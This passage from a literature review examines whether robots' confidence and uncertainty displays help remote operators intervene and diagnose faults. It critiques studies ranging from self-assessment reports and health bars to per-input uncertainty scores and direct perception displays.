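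Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report. Some of the drop in failures may therefore have come from people giving up on robots that would have failed, rather than getting more robots to the goal. The payment rules made this reasonable. Participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all of them for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each manual move. Thirty manual moves lost them as many points as aborting, and aborting lost them fewer points on average than leaving the robot to itself whenever the chance of failure exceeded 60%.

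A hospital might give very different weights to delays and damage. More aborted trips are a good result if a late box of supplies matters little and a damaged robot costs a great deal, but they may not be if the box contains blood for an operation.

The reports did not significantly raise trust, measured by ratings of how capable and how reliable the robot seemed. How well the robot drove had a large effect on both ratings. A robot that correctly warns of its own failure shouldn't make people trust its driving more, so this result doesn't count against the reports.

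### People followed random reports too

The random reports are the most interesting part of the experiment because they resemble what a robot that assesses its own ability poorly would produce. Conlon and colleagues plotted the outcomes and trust ratings for these reports but left them out of the statistical tests, so the tests don't show whether a wrong report is worse than no report.

They did test how people shared control with the robot. Their measure is the number of moves the robot made minus the number the person made, divided by the total. It ranges from 1, when the robot makes every move, to −1, when the person does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is 0.5.

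People drove the robot themselves significantly more when the report said "bad" or "very bad" than when it said "fair", "good" or "very good". This held when the analysis included the random reports, and Conlon and colleagues observed that people tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. A participant given a random report of "very good" would have let the robot drive itself on a route full of craters, at least until they came into view.

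This shows that a confidence report can change whether the operator or the robot drives, and that people don't easily recognize a bad report. The participants had little chance to recognize one, since the map ahead of the robot was dark and each person had only a few tasks with reports.

Some participants still used automatic control after a "bad" or "very bad" report, though much less often. Conlon and colleagues suggest investigating whether this reflects a bias towards automation. It could also have been good judgement, because a participant could let the robot drive across open ground and take over near a crater. The report covered the whole trip, so it didn't help participants decide when to take over.

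### Reports that change during the task

A confidence report made before the trip soon goes out of date. If someone parks a trolley across the corridor after the hospital robot sets off, the screen will still show "very good". In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot updates its report when its position stops matching the prediction.

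The software simulates the trip and stores where the robot should be at each moment. Every second during the trip, it compares the robot's actual position with the stored one by computing a surprise index, the total probability of all positions less likely than the one observed. Suppose the robot should be 5 m along the corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 m, but is only 3 m along. The index is then about 0.046, the chance of being at least two standard deviations off in either direction. If the designer has set the threshold at 0.05, the index is below it, so the software runs new simulations and issues a new report.

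The check takes about 3 milliseconds, but each new report took 46 seconds on average in the simulated tests because the software had to run a detailed simulator ten times. That delay is acceptable if the robot has stopped. If the robot is rolling towards a staircase, the report would come far too late, so the operator would need to treat the trigger for a new report as her warning.

The method also depends on the robot detecting what has gone wrong. The researchers put printed markers on the obstacles so that the camera could identify them and the software could add them to the simulation. If the hospital robot's detector misses the trolley's low shelf, the robot's movement will no longer match the predictions, and the check will trigger. But the new simulations won't include the shelf, so the robot may still report "very good". The study's interface displayed both the match with the predictions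 and the confidence in the outcome. An operator who saw a poor match next to high confidence would have reason to suspect that the robot had missed something.

The only trial with a person was a demonstration. In ten runs, a cardboard box blocked a real robot, which stopped and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and returned control, and the report changed to "very good confidence". The supervisor was the paper's first author, who presumably knew about the box, and every run included the report. The demonstration therefore shows that the system works from start to finish, but it doesn't show whether the system helps operators.

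In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) tested a continuously updated display with only eight operators. The display was a bar, like those in video games, that went gradually from green through amber to red as the robot's "health" fell. Health means how much conditions such as rough ground, obstacles and laser noise are impairing the robot's performance. The operators were told that a robot with lower health was more likely to fail, although health isn't a forecast of success.

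Participants supervised a simulated robot in a search-and-rescue arena and switched between automatic navigation and joystick control. On a second screen, they judged whether pairs of rotated objects were the same.

| Average | With health bar | Without health bar | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the route | 174 | 175 | 0.96 |
| Share of the run under manual control | 49% | 40% | 0.08 |
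| Share of the run with an "unhealthy" robot | 62% | 78% | 0.17 |
| Manual control while the robot was "unhealthy" | 65% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Correct answers on the second task | 90% | 95% | 0.02 |

Operators with the bar drove an unhealthy robot by hand more of the time, but they finished no sooner and did slightly worse on the second task. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the bar gave operators one more thing to look at, which fits the results for the drivers who had to watch a heartbeat.

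They also conclude that the extra manual control lowered the risk of failure, but their results include no count of failures. The operators had just heard that they could use the bar to decide when to switch, so the longer manual control mostly shows that they followed that suggestion. Each condition also had its own arena, and the arena used with the bar may have been easier or harder. Finally, the study made 13 comparisons. If these were independent and the bar had no effect, there would still be about an even chance of at least one significant result.

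The participants' comments are more useful than the averages. Before anyone explained the bar, one participant thought its number was a countdown in seconds. Another understood red and green but didn't know what to do about amber. Three felt that the colours sometimes didn't match the robot's state. With the bar, the robot still counted as unhealthy for 62% of the run, so operators would have seen amber or red most of the time, and the bar could do little to pick out the moments that mattered.

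### A screen or a hesitant arm

A robot can also signal uncertainty by moving differently. *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) compared this with displaying uncertainty on a screen. Thirty-six people worked beside a robot arm, packing boxes with factory pills, some of which might be defective. The robot indicated how confident it was that its box was fine, and the person then chose whether to ship the package or send it for testing.

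Half the participants saw the robot's confidence on a phone attached to the arm, as an array of 100 small pill boxes with some lit. For the other half, the arm hovered over the box for up to six seconds and then moved more slowly when it was less confident. Everyone packed ten boxes at each of three levels: low confidence (mostly 15–25%), high confidence (mostly 90–99%) and 100%.

People who saw the hesitant arm shipped an average of 7.0 out of ten packages, compared with 4.7 for those with the screen. When the robot was always 100% confident, 12 of the 18 people with the arm shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of the 18 with the screen. At this confidence level, six people with the screen changed their minds about a package, and nobody with the arm did. Several people were suspicious of a screen that always showed 100%, and one thought a fault had made the robot overconfident.

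Schömbs and colleagues count shipping as correct only at 100% confidence, which makes the moving arm look better at that level. By the same rule, people should have tested every package at 90–99%, but on average they shipped 7.2 of the ten in the high-confidence sessions. People with the arm shipped more overall, so they probably made more of these errors. The study never specified whether any pills were defective, so "correct" means that a person followed a rule about the robot's stated confidence, not that they made a good decision about the pills.

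The interviews suggest why the two groups behaved differently. Most people who saw the robot's confidence on a screen set themselves a threshold, often around 90 or 95%, while those who saw it in the arm's movement tended to describe the robot as either confident or not. A short pause at 95% confidence is easy to overlook, and people have no reason to think about percentages when the arm moves normally.

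One measure in the study is hard to interpret. After ten boxes at 100% confidence, people with the screen estimated the average at 76%, and their answers varied widely. They were asked for the robot's average "uncertainty", but their answers were analyzed as confidence, so some people may have correctly answered 0%.

The experiment had no condition without a confidence signal and involved no handover, so it can't show whether either signal improves interventions. Hesitation seems a poor choice for remote work, because the hospital operator would see the arm pause on her video and might blame the connection, a jammed motor or a person in the way. It also slows the arm, which took about nine seconds longer per box at low confidence than at full confidence.

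### When uncertainty changes the controls

In the studies discussed so far, the operator decides how to respond to the robot's uncertainty. Two other systems use the uncertainty to change how the person and the robot share the work. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) uses it to decide what kind of help to request.

The robot's policy generates 50 possible movements from the current situation, and the software estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help from the operator. If some movements go towards a red bin and the rest towards a blue bin, the operator can remove almost all the uncertainty by choosing a bin. If the movements differ mainly in one dimension, such as the gripper's angle, the operator needs to correct only that. If they vary widely in many dimensions, the operator should take full control.

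Full control would nearly always score highest on this basis, because the method assumes the operator knows what to do. The software therefore multiplies each option's score by a factor that is lower for more demanding help. In the study, the factors were 1.0 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for full control. Suppose the movements towards the two bins initially score 0.60 with no help, 0.96 with a choice, 0.75 with a correction and 1.00 with full control. The adjusted scores are 0.60, 0.92, 0.66 and 0.86, so the robot asks for a choice.

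Ten people used this system on a real robot arm that had to pick up a part, fit it into a holder and drop it into the right bin. The policy had no camera input, so only the person could see where the part was, how the holder was turned and which bin was correct. Coloured lights near the gripper showed what kind of help the robot needed. In the comparison condition, the robot handed over full control whenever the variance of its planned actions passed a threshold.

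All ten participants completed the task with both systems. They needed significantly less time and gave significantly less input with the system that offered several kinds of help, though the input measure counted each moment of full control five times as heavily as a moment of correction. Ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly. Seven participants preferred the system with several kinds of help, while the other three liked having only one mode to manage and more control.

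These results support using policy uncertainty to ask for less than a full takeover. The hospital operator might only have to choose whether the arm passes the trolley on the left or the right. But the method treats every spread of movements as a need for help. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge that the spread may come from demonstrations that show several valid ways to do the task, in which case the robot asks for help it doesn't need. Failing to ask for needed help is worse. In simulations, the policy sometimes failed to generate the full range of options, which made the robot appear more certain than it should have. Their robot also gave people no way to step in unless it asked.

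*SPIRIT* adjusts the operator's control according to the uncertainty in the robot's perception. The robot is an arm on a platform hung from a crane. The operator moves it with a hand-held second arm that passes forces back to her hand. When uncertainty about the target's position is fairly low, half of the command comes from the operator and half from software that pulls towards the target. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the software stops pulling and the operator has full control. A headset displays the robot's confidence and the current division of control, and a foot pedal lets the operator change that division herself.

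Fifteen people with little or no experience used it to grasp a valve handle they couldn't see directly. The researchers made the perception fail in some of the trials.

| Condition | Succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual control, ordinary video | 13 of 15 | 160 s |
| Full manual control, force feedback and headset | 14 of 15 | 149 s |
| *SPIRIT*, perception working | 15 of 15 | 62 s |
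| *SPIRIT*, perception failing | 15 of 15 | 78 s |
| Software keeps pulling, perception failing | 6 of 15 | 335 s |

The last comparison shows a large difference, but the test was harsh. To imitate the failure without breaking the robot, the researchers made the pulling force shake ten times a second, so people without *SPIRIT* had to work against a vibrating arm. A real error might pull steadily towards the wrong place, which would be harder to notice and perhaps easier to resist.

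Neither study separates the effect of the display from that of the control method. Hagenow and Shah compared two ways of sharing control, and their lights showed the kind of help needed but not an uncertainty value. In *SPIRIT*, the operators who benefited most also had software that stopped pulling at the right moment, which would have helped them even if the confidence figure had been hidden. The headset and force feedback were paired in the manual conditions, so that comparison doesn't separate their effects either.

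The *SPIRIT* operators rated the headset 6.75 out of 8 for helping them understand changes in the division of control, but they were judging the whole headset, which also showed live video and a three-dimensional model. To find out what the confidence display adds, the researchers would need to keep the automatic switching and show the confidence figure to only half the operators. The display might be most useful when the switching is wrong, because the operator would then have a reason to press the pedal.

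### Position uncertainty and what remote operators ask for

None of the works in this section reports a controlled test of whether operators intervene better when they can see localization uncertainty. *SPIRIT* comes closest. It locates the valve by matching a laser or depth scan to a three-dimensional model of the site, which also locates the robot within that model, so the confidence it displays is partly confidence in the robot's position. But the experiment changed other things along with the display, so it does not isolate the display's effect.

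*Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Aided Robot Teleoperation System* (Vyas, 2018), a master's thesis written at the European Space Agency, proposes showing operators the uncertainty in an object's position relative to the gripper. The robot has two arms, one with a camera and one with a gripper. To bring the gripper to an object, the software has to follow a chain from the camera to the first arm's tip, then to that arm's base, the second arm's base and finally the gripper, and each link adds error. If the camera's angle on its mount is off by half a degree, an object one metre away will appear almost 9 mm from its true position.

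The thesis estimates the error in each link and combines these estimates while the robot is running. Its experiments check whether the predicted uncertainty matches the measured errors. An operator's display would need that match, but the experiments don't show that operators benefit from the display. Vyas gives a good reason to want one. In an earlier experiment, an astronaut on the International Space Station guided a robot on Earth through an assembly task with sub-millimetre tolerances. External cameras tracked that robot's position, but a robot on Mars wouldn't have them.

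The remote vehicle experts did not ask for position uncertainty, but they had no opportunity to rate it. None of the 57 items that Wolf and Diermeyer put to them covers it. The nearest are sensor quality and the map. The table shows some of the ratings for the period when the operator is in control, again from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary):

| Display item | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
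|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Vehicle's predicted path | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Delay in the connection | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Network quality | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Sensor quality | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| AI confidence score | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The experts wanted to know who was in control, where the vehicle would go and whether the connection was good enough for steering. For remote driving, the rating for AI confidence rose to 1.00 when the operator was about to hand control back, and two experts included a step at that point in which the vehicle checks its own confidence. An operator who has just steered a robot around a trolley would probably also want to know whether it can manage the rest of the corridor, as the supervisor in the cardboard-box demonstration did.

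Wolf and Diermeyer left the confidence score out of their interface because the experts rated it below 1 for remote assistance. The 36 people who later tried the interface by clicking through photographs of a street therefore never saw or rated one. Four of them complained that the screen already showed too much information.

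## Do uncertainty displays help operators find what went wrong?

A short search found no published experiment in which people had to name the cause of a robot's or vehicle's trouble with and without an uncertainty display, so the evidence is indirect. People in the existing experiments mostly had to notice trouble or take control, and they could do both without knowing the cause. The hospital operator can too, but the trouble can come back if the cause isn't fixed. If the robot's map position is two metres off, she can steer it past the linen trolley, but it will stop again at the next wall.

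The displays may explain the lack of tests. According to *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, most methods of communicating a robot's uncertainty convey a yes-or-no state, a single probability, an impending failure or one hesitant gesture. None of these distinguishes one cause from another, so researchers had little reason to ask people about causes.

### What a direct test would need

To test this, researchers would need a robot with several known faults. For the hospital robot, they could make the detector miss the trolley's low shelf in some runs, shift the map position in others, and put the policy in an unfamiliar scene in the rest. After each failure, operators would choose the cause from a list. All operators would have the same video, map and controls, but only half would see the uncertainty display. The researchers would compare how often each group chose the right cause and how long its members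 took.

Das and colleagues used a similar design, but their simulated kitchen robot gave written explanations instead of an uncertainty display. They combined six causes with five objects to produce 30 failures. Each participant diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with one kind of explanation or none. The researchers scored the improvement between the two sets, which accounts for differences in initial skill. The fullest explanations helped with internal faults as well as visible ones. Researchers could repeat the study with an uncertainty display in place of the explanations, but they would also have to measure response time, which Das and colleagues did not score.

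*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) had participants use four interfaces to identify when a robot had failed and why, while a supervisor timed them with a stopwatch. Timing for the "why" question started only after participants had seen the true time of the failure, so someone who was slow to notice the failure could still get a good time for explaining it.

A list of causes should allow more than one answer. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021) let participants select several causes for each failure. For failures with more than one cause, the paper measured recall, the share of the true causes that a participant found, because missing a cause mattered more than adding a wrong one.

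A diagnosis should allow for several causes, because some failures need more than one correction. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) replayed 386 blocked attempts by a two-handed robot and tried different corrections on each. Changing the timing repaired 127 of the 133 timing failures, and pushing harder repaired 81 of the 134 force failures. Of the 119 failures with both causes, the two corrections together repaired 81, while new timing alone repaired 3 and more force alone repaired none. A diagnosis that always named a single cause led to only 211 repairs. Trying the likelier correction first, and then both if it failed, led to 297, as many as knowing the true cause. A test of an uncertainty display should accept "I can't tell" as an answer and check whether the operator's next step would fix the failure.

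Researchers must also stage the faults so that operators can't identify them from incidental details of the scene. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes an image classifier that identified the causes of failed grasps with a score of 0.998. One of the artificial faults had moved a container, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture. From new camera angles, its accuracy fell to 0.605. Operators could learn a similar shortcut if the trolley stood on the left whenever the researchers had disabled the detector.

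Diagnostic accuracy should also be compared with a sensible baseline. If the detector causes half of the failures, an operator who always blames it will be right half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65%, a study would need about 170 diagnoses per group, such as 14 operators diagnosing 12 faults each. It would need more if operators differ widely in skill.

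Asking people whether they understood the cause, as the online study of early alerts did, would be easier but much less informative.

### A warning has to be selective

An uncertainty signal helps operators find a fault only if it responds more to one kind of fault than to others. In an invented example, perception causes 50 of every 100 faults. A detection warning lights up in 35 of those 50 faults, but also in 20 of the other 50. When the warning is lit, perception is therefore the cause in 35 of 55 cases, or 64%. With no such warning system, the operator would have guessed 50%.

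If the warning lit in only 10% of the other faults, it would be right in 35 of 40 cases, or 88%. Making the original warning more sensitive helps much less:

| Lights in perception faults | Lights in other faults | Chance of a perception fault when lit | Chance of a perception fault when unlit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 71% | 0% |

A lit warning multiplies the odds of a perception fault by the ratio of the warning's sensitivity to its rate of false lights. In the first row, that ratio is 70/40, or 1.75. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 2.5, while cutting false lights to 10% would raise it to 7, so selectivity matters more than sensitivity when the warning is lit. Sensitivity matters more when the warning is off, because if the warning never misses a perception fault, the operator can rule one out.

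Selectivity is hard to achieve when a robot's parts depend on one another. A smeared lens, for example, could set off warnings for the detector, the map position and the policy together. Lowering a warning's threshold usually makes it more sensitive, but it also makes the warning light more often for other faults.

### A separate score for each input

Most estimates of policy uncertainty give one number for the whole policy. Keller and colleagues also measured distance from the training demonstrations separately for each of a VLA's inputs, which comes closest to a selective signal among the estimates described so far. They used small calculations called heads, which read a trained model's embeddings without changing what the robot does.

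The score is called the kernel variance. Its formula is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here z is the rescaled embedding of the current input, and Z is the set of embeddings from the training demonstrations. The function k measures the similarity of two embeddings as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. K is a table of the similarities between all pairs of demonstrations. λ is a small constant, 0.001 or 0.01 in the two main versions, and I is the identity matrix, so λI adds λ to each entry on K's diagonal.

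The score starts at 1 and falls as the demonstrations cover the current situation better. The table K stops near-copies from counting twice. If one demonstration has a similarity of 0.5 to the current situation, adding a near-copy of it leaves the score at about 0.75. Adding an equally similar demonstration on the opposite side of the current situation instead lowers the score to about 0.53. The formula uses only the demonstrations' inputs, so the score does not depend on whether the robot succeeds.

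Four "raw" heads read the workspace camera, the wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's state (the arm's own position readings) before the model mixes them. Four "fused" heads read the same inputs after mixing. Keller and colleagues tested them on a small VLA called SmolVLA in the ten longer LIBERO tasks. They altered the starting scene in 17 ways and measured how well each head separated altered scenes from normal ones. The table shows the AUROC of the raw heads for some of the changes, with 0.5 as chance:

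| Change | Workspace camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Robot state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly reworded | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Workspace camera shifted (4 cm) and turned (6°) | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrist image blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reported hand position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lights dimmed to 40% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
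| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Another task's instruction, with its objects absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first four rows, only the altered input's score rises, which seems ideal for finding faults. Keller and colleagues point out that this is partly automatic, because a head that receives only the instruction can't respond to a blacked-out camera. The result for the hand position is still useful, because one of the two heads that score the whole policy missed that change completely and the other mostly missed it. This may be an easy case, though, because the test used only starting scenes, in which the arm's position probably varies little. A 3 cm error would be harder to detect in the middle of a task.

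Dimming the lights raises both cameras' scores, and so does moving the object. An operator who saw this would know the pictures were unusual, but not whether the cause was the lights, the lenses or the object. In the last row, no raw head's score rises, because the scene and the instruction are each familiar and only their combination is wrong.

The fused heads detect the wrong combination, with scores of 0.99 for the fused state head and 0.81 for the fused instruction head. But they are less selective. Blacking out the wrist image raised the fused instruction head's score to 0.94, so an operator relying on that head might reword a good instruction.

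Selectivity also declines once the robot is moving. Keller and colleagues made 12 kinds of changes in the middle of a task and examined the next 50 steps. When they switched to another task's instruction, the raw instruction head stayed at 0.50 because that instruction was in its training data. The state head rose to 0.68, the wrist camera head to 0.63 and the workspace camera head to 0.59, because the robot had started moving differently. An operator would therefore see raised scores for every input except the instruction, which was the one at fault. When the wrist image froze, the wrist camera head scored 0.48, presumably because each frozen picture still looked normal.

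Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause failure. The wrist head detected mild image noise with an AUROC of 0.82, but the noise caused no observed loss of success. The better whole-policy head detected several changes almost perfectly, yet some of these lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points while others made the robot fail every time. Scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points.

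The number of training demonstrations for each task also predicts which tasks will go well. Across the ten tasks, its rank correlation with success was 0.82, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 for the two heads' whole-policy scores. A head can still be useful in a new building, where nobody has a relevant count, but these correlations do little to explain why one attempt at a familiar task failed when another succeeded.

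The scores were weak at predicting failure across standard starting scenes of the same task, with a best AUROC of 0.61. Much of the difficulty was that 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeated runs from the same scene, which a score computed before the run can't predict. The best AUROC was 0.79 for deliberately altered inputs.

Keller and colleagues say that the heads do not establish which input caused a failure or which correction would help. They suggest using the scores to decide whether to check the wrist camera or reword an instruction, but no human operator has tried this. To work out what a high score means, the hospital operator would also need the two rates from the invented example, measured on real robot faults, and an AUROC for altered and normal scenes doesn't provide those rates.

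### Separate uncertainty for steering and speed

In the thesis on replacing the heartbeat display with peripheral light and vibration, Kunze also tested a simpler division with drivers, to see whether it helped to show a car's uncertainty about steering and speed control separately. One display had a single car icon. The other had a steering wheel for steering and the usual cruise-control symbol for speed. Icons turned from blue to red and shook when uncertainty rose.

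Twenty people drove a simulator at 70 mph, once with each display. In each drive, the automation failed four seconds before the car would have hit the vehicle ahead, without a takeover request. The steering failed on a curve with fading lane markings, and the speed control failed on a straight road in fog. The separate icons correctly showed which function was uncertain.

Drivers did not take over significantly better with separate icons than with a single icon. In the curve, the minimum time to collision averaged 1.39 seconds with separate icons and 1.20 with the single icon. On the straight road, it averaged 2.28 and 2.25 seconds. Takeover time and sideways acceleration did not differ significantly either. This was a weak test of the displays because drivers had no other task and had to watch the road throughout, so they could often see the problem themselves.

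Nobody asked the drivers to name the fault. The closest evidence comes from interviews, where 13 of the 20 said the two displays gave them different expectations about where the car might fail. Eight of those 13 preferred the separate icons, while five of the other seven preferred the single icon. Some people seem to have treated any red, shaking icon as a sign to take over. That was enough for the driving task but would not have told them what was wrong.

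Ten drivers preferred the separate icons overall, eight preferred the single icon, and two were undecided. Supporters of separate icons mostly said they knew more about the system, while opponents complained of unnecessary detail and extra workload. Some drivers feared they would take over only the function shown in red, although a failure of either function switched off both. The data don't confirm this fear. In the curve, three of ten drivers with separate icons touched neither the brake nor the accelerator, compared with one of ten with the single icon. On the straight road, three of ten with separate icons didn't steer, compared with five of ten with the single icon.

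The journal article on this experiment, *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), gives a more favourable account. Kunze and colleagues report that the effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, with less experienced drivers benefiting most, and that added workload was a major obstacle. The thesis analysis found no significant effect of experience and didn't report whether the display's effect varied with experience. Experienced drivers may be able to tell from the road which function is performing poorly, which would make the icons more useful to novices. With only 20 participants and two differing analyses, the result justifies a larger experiment but is not firm enough to design a display around.

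### Showing what the machine detected

Designers can also show the operator what the machine has recognized instead of how uncertain it is. Colley and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, which noted that abstract uncertainty symbols may hide the source of the uncertainty. That study coloured the things the car had recognized in the driver's view of the road, which improved situation awareness without changing trust or mental workload. It didn't measure whether people could find faults, but a passenger who sees an uncoloured cyclist can tell that the car hasn't recognized that cyclist.

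The most direct comparison of the two approaches is a pilot study by Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2016), *Towards Trustworthy Automation*. Ten people watched videos in a simulator while the car drove itself for three to five minutes, then had five seconds' warning before they had to drive. The handover came because of a fixed obstacle such as roadworks, because another vehicle was behaving unpredictably, or for no visible reason. Each person used five interfaces:

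| Interface | What it added to the countdown |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing |
| Confidence | A smiling, neutral or frowning face |
| General warning | A generic hazard symbol in roughly the right place |
| Detailed warning | A symbol for the particular hazard |
| Complete | The face and the detailed warning |

Rezvani and colleagues measured "search time", the time a driver needed to find the reason for the handover. It was shortest with the detailed warning, followed closely by the general warning and the complete interface. Drivers took longer with the confidence face. When another vehicle was behaving unpredictably, they also braked and accelerated harder with the face than with the hazard warnings. The researchers conclude that showing the car's confidence made people uneasy and that showing the hazard improved their awareness and driving.

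This fits the idea that operators need to know what the trouble is, but search time is a rough measure of whether they know. The researchers used head and eye movements to measure how long drivers took to look ahead and steady their gaze, so a driver could look at the wrong vehicle and still get a good score. The detailed warning also told drivers what the trouble was, and it was always right. The paper reports no statistical tests of these differences, and ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

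These handovers also all happened for reasons outside the car. A hazard symbol can direct a driver's attention to roadworks, but it can't show that the car has estimated its own position incorrectly.

*Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* (Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak, 2016) came closer to showing a robot's internal errors. Twenty people told a robot to pick up objects, put them down or clean surfaces. The robot worked out each command from the person's words, where they were pointing and the objects in the room. It then repeated the command aloud, gestured at the target and asked whether it was right.

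In one condition, people also had a screen that showed the intermediate steps. It coloured and numbered the objects and surfaces the robot had detected, marked the robot's estimate of where the person was pointing, and displayed the words the robot had recognised and the command it had inferred. With this screen, people's commands were significantly more accurate and took less time. A virtual-reality headset showing the same information worked less well.

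One participant worked out that a command had failed because the robot had transcribed "dust" as "does" and so found no action in the sentence. The spoken reply could reveal that the robot had misunderstood, but only the transcript showed where the error began. A speech confidence of 70% might have made the participant suspect a transcription error, but they would still have had to guess which word was wrong.

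When the researchers removed the screen for the last five commands, the improvement disappeared. People may need to see each error as it happens, because the next one will be different. Participants rated their understanding of the robot very highly both with and without the screen, although their performance differed. This is another reason to test directly whether participants can name the fault.

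Perlmutter and colleagues tested everyone without the screen first, so they had to correct for practice by assuming that people improved by the same percentage between each pair of sessions. Eight of the 20 participants still preferred no visual display. The study supports showing what a robot has perceived, but it didn't test showing the robot's uncertainty, and nobody took control of the robot.

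### Why seeing the error can be better than a confidence value

A confidence value can reveal a fault only if the model's confidence drops when it is wrong. A direct display of what the robot detected has no such requirement, because the operator compares it with what she can see. The table applies this to the hospital robot:

| Fault | Confidence display | Direct display |
|---|---|---|
| Detector takes the trolley for a person | The score may be high or low | The word "person" appears on a trolley |
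| Detector misses the low shelf | No score for the shelf | The trolley's outline ends above the shelf |
| Map position is two metres out | The ellipse may be small | Laser readings don't line up with the walls on the map |
| Robot believes it is at a different but identical door | The ellipse is small | Readings line up, but the room number on the map doesn't match the video |
| Policy picks a movement through the trolley | Uncertainty may be low | The planned movement crosses the trolley |
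| A wheel has jammed | All values may look normal | Nothing, unless the screen compares commanded and actual movement |

The direct display has the advantage in the first five rows because the operator has an independent source of information, usually the video, and it loses that advantage without one. If the shelf is outside the camera's view, the operator can't tell a missing outline from a missing shelf. She also can't easily judge from a flat picture whether the robot has located an object at 2.0 or 2.4 metres, so an uncertainty range for the distance might be more useful.

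Direct displays also take time to read. In a busy ward, the operator might have to compare twenty outlines with the video while checking the map. Colley and colleagues note that one earlier display of other road users' predicted paths increased mental workload, so showing everything the robot has detected or predicted may add to the operator's workload too.

### Does confidence tell the operator where to look first?

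A defender of confidence values could accept all this and still argue that they help, because the operator can't check everything at once. The values would only have to direct her to the right outline or map, where she would see the error herself.

The time this saves depends on how many things the operator has to check and how selective the signal is. Suppose that in the invented perception warning example, the map position causes 30% of the faults and the policy 20%. The operator can check the detections, the map or the planned movement in 20 seconds each, and she always recognizes the fault when she reaches it. Without a warning, she would check them in order, starting with the one that fails most often.

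| Signal | Average number of checks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 34 s |
| Warning that lights in 40% of other faults | 1.67 | 33 s |
| Warning that lights in 10% of other faults | 1.55 | 31 s |
| Signal that always points to the right part | 1.00 | 20 s |

The unselective warning saves less than a second and the selective one saves three seconds, which hardly matters once the robot has stopped. If each check meant telephoning a ward and took five minutes, the warnings would save about 9 and 45 seconds respectively. Confidence values may therefore do little to help an operator choose among three parts of a robot that are quick to inspect.

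Uncertainty displays could help much more within one part of the robot's system, such as its object detector. If one of twenty detections is wrong, an operator who checks them in random order will look at 10.5 on average to find it. If the wrong one is always among the five with the lowest scores, and she checks those first, the average falls to three. This is a good argument for colouring the outlines of doubtful objects, provided that the detector's scores rank its errors that well.

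Rezvani and colleagues found that drivers took slightly longer to find the reason with the complete interface, which added the face to the detailed warning, than with the warning alone. They suspect that clutter slowed the drivers. This result doesn't support the reply, but it is a poor test of it because the face expressed confidence in the car as a whole and couldn't direct drivers to a particular place.

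The greater danger is that a confidence value will lead the operator to check the wrong thing first. If the detector has missed the trolley's shelf but reports low confidence in a bag on the far wall, she will look at the bag first. If the policy's confidence has recovered after a dropped box, she may check the policy last. A robot that names the cause of its own failure could mislead her similarly. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, models that diagnosed failed grasps from camera images did no better than always naming the most common cause, and their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

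An experiment with four groups of operators could test whether confidence values help operators decide where to look first. One group would have only the ordinary video and map, the second would also see confidence values, the third would see the detections and planned movements drawn directly, and the fourth would see both. If confidence values do help, the fourth group should name the cause faster than the third. The experiment would also need to include faults where the confidence values point to the wrong part, and the fourth group might well be slower on those.
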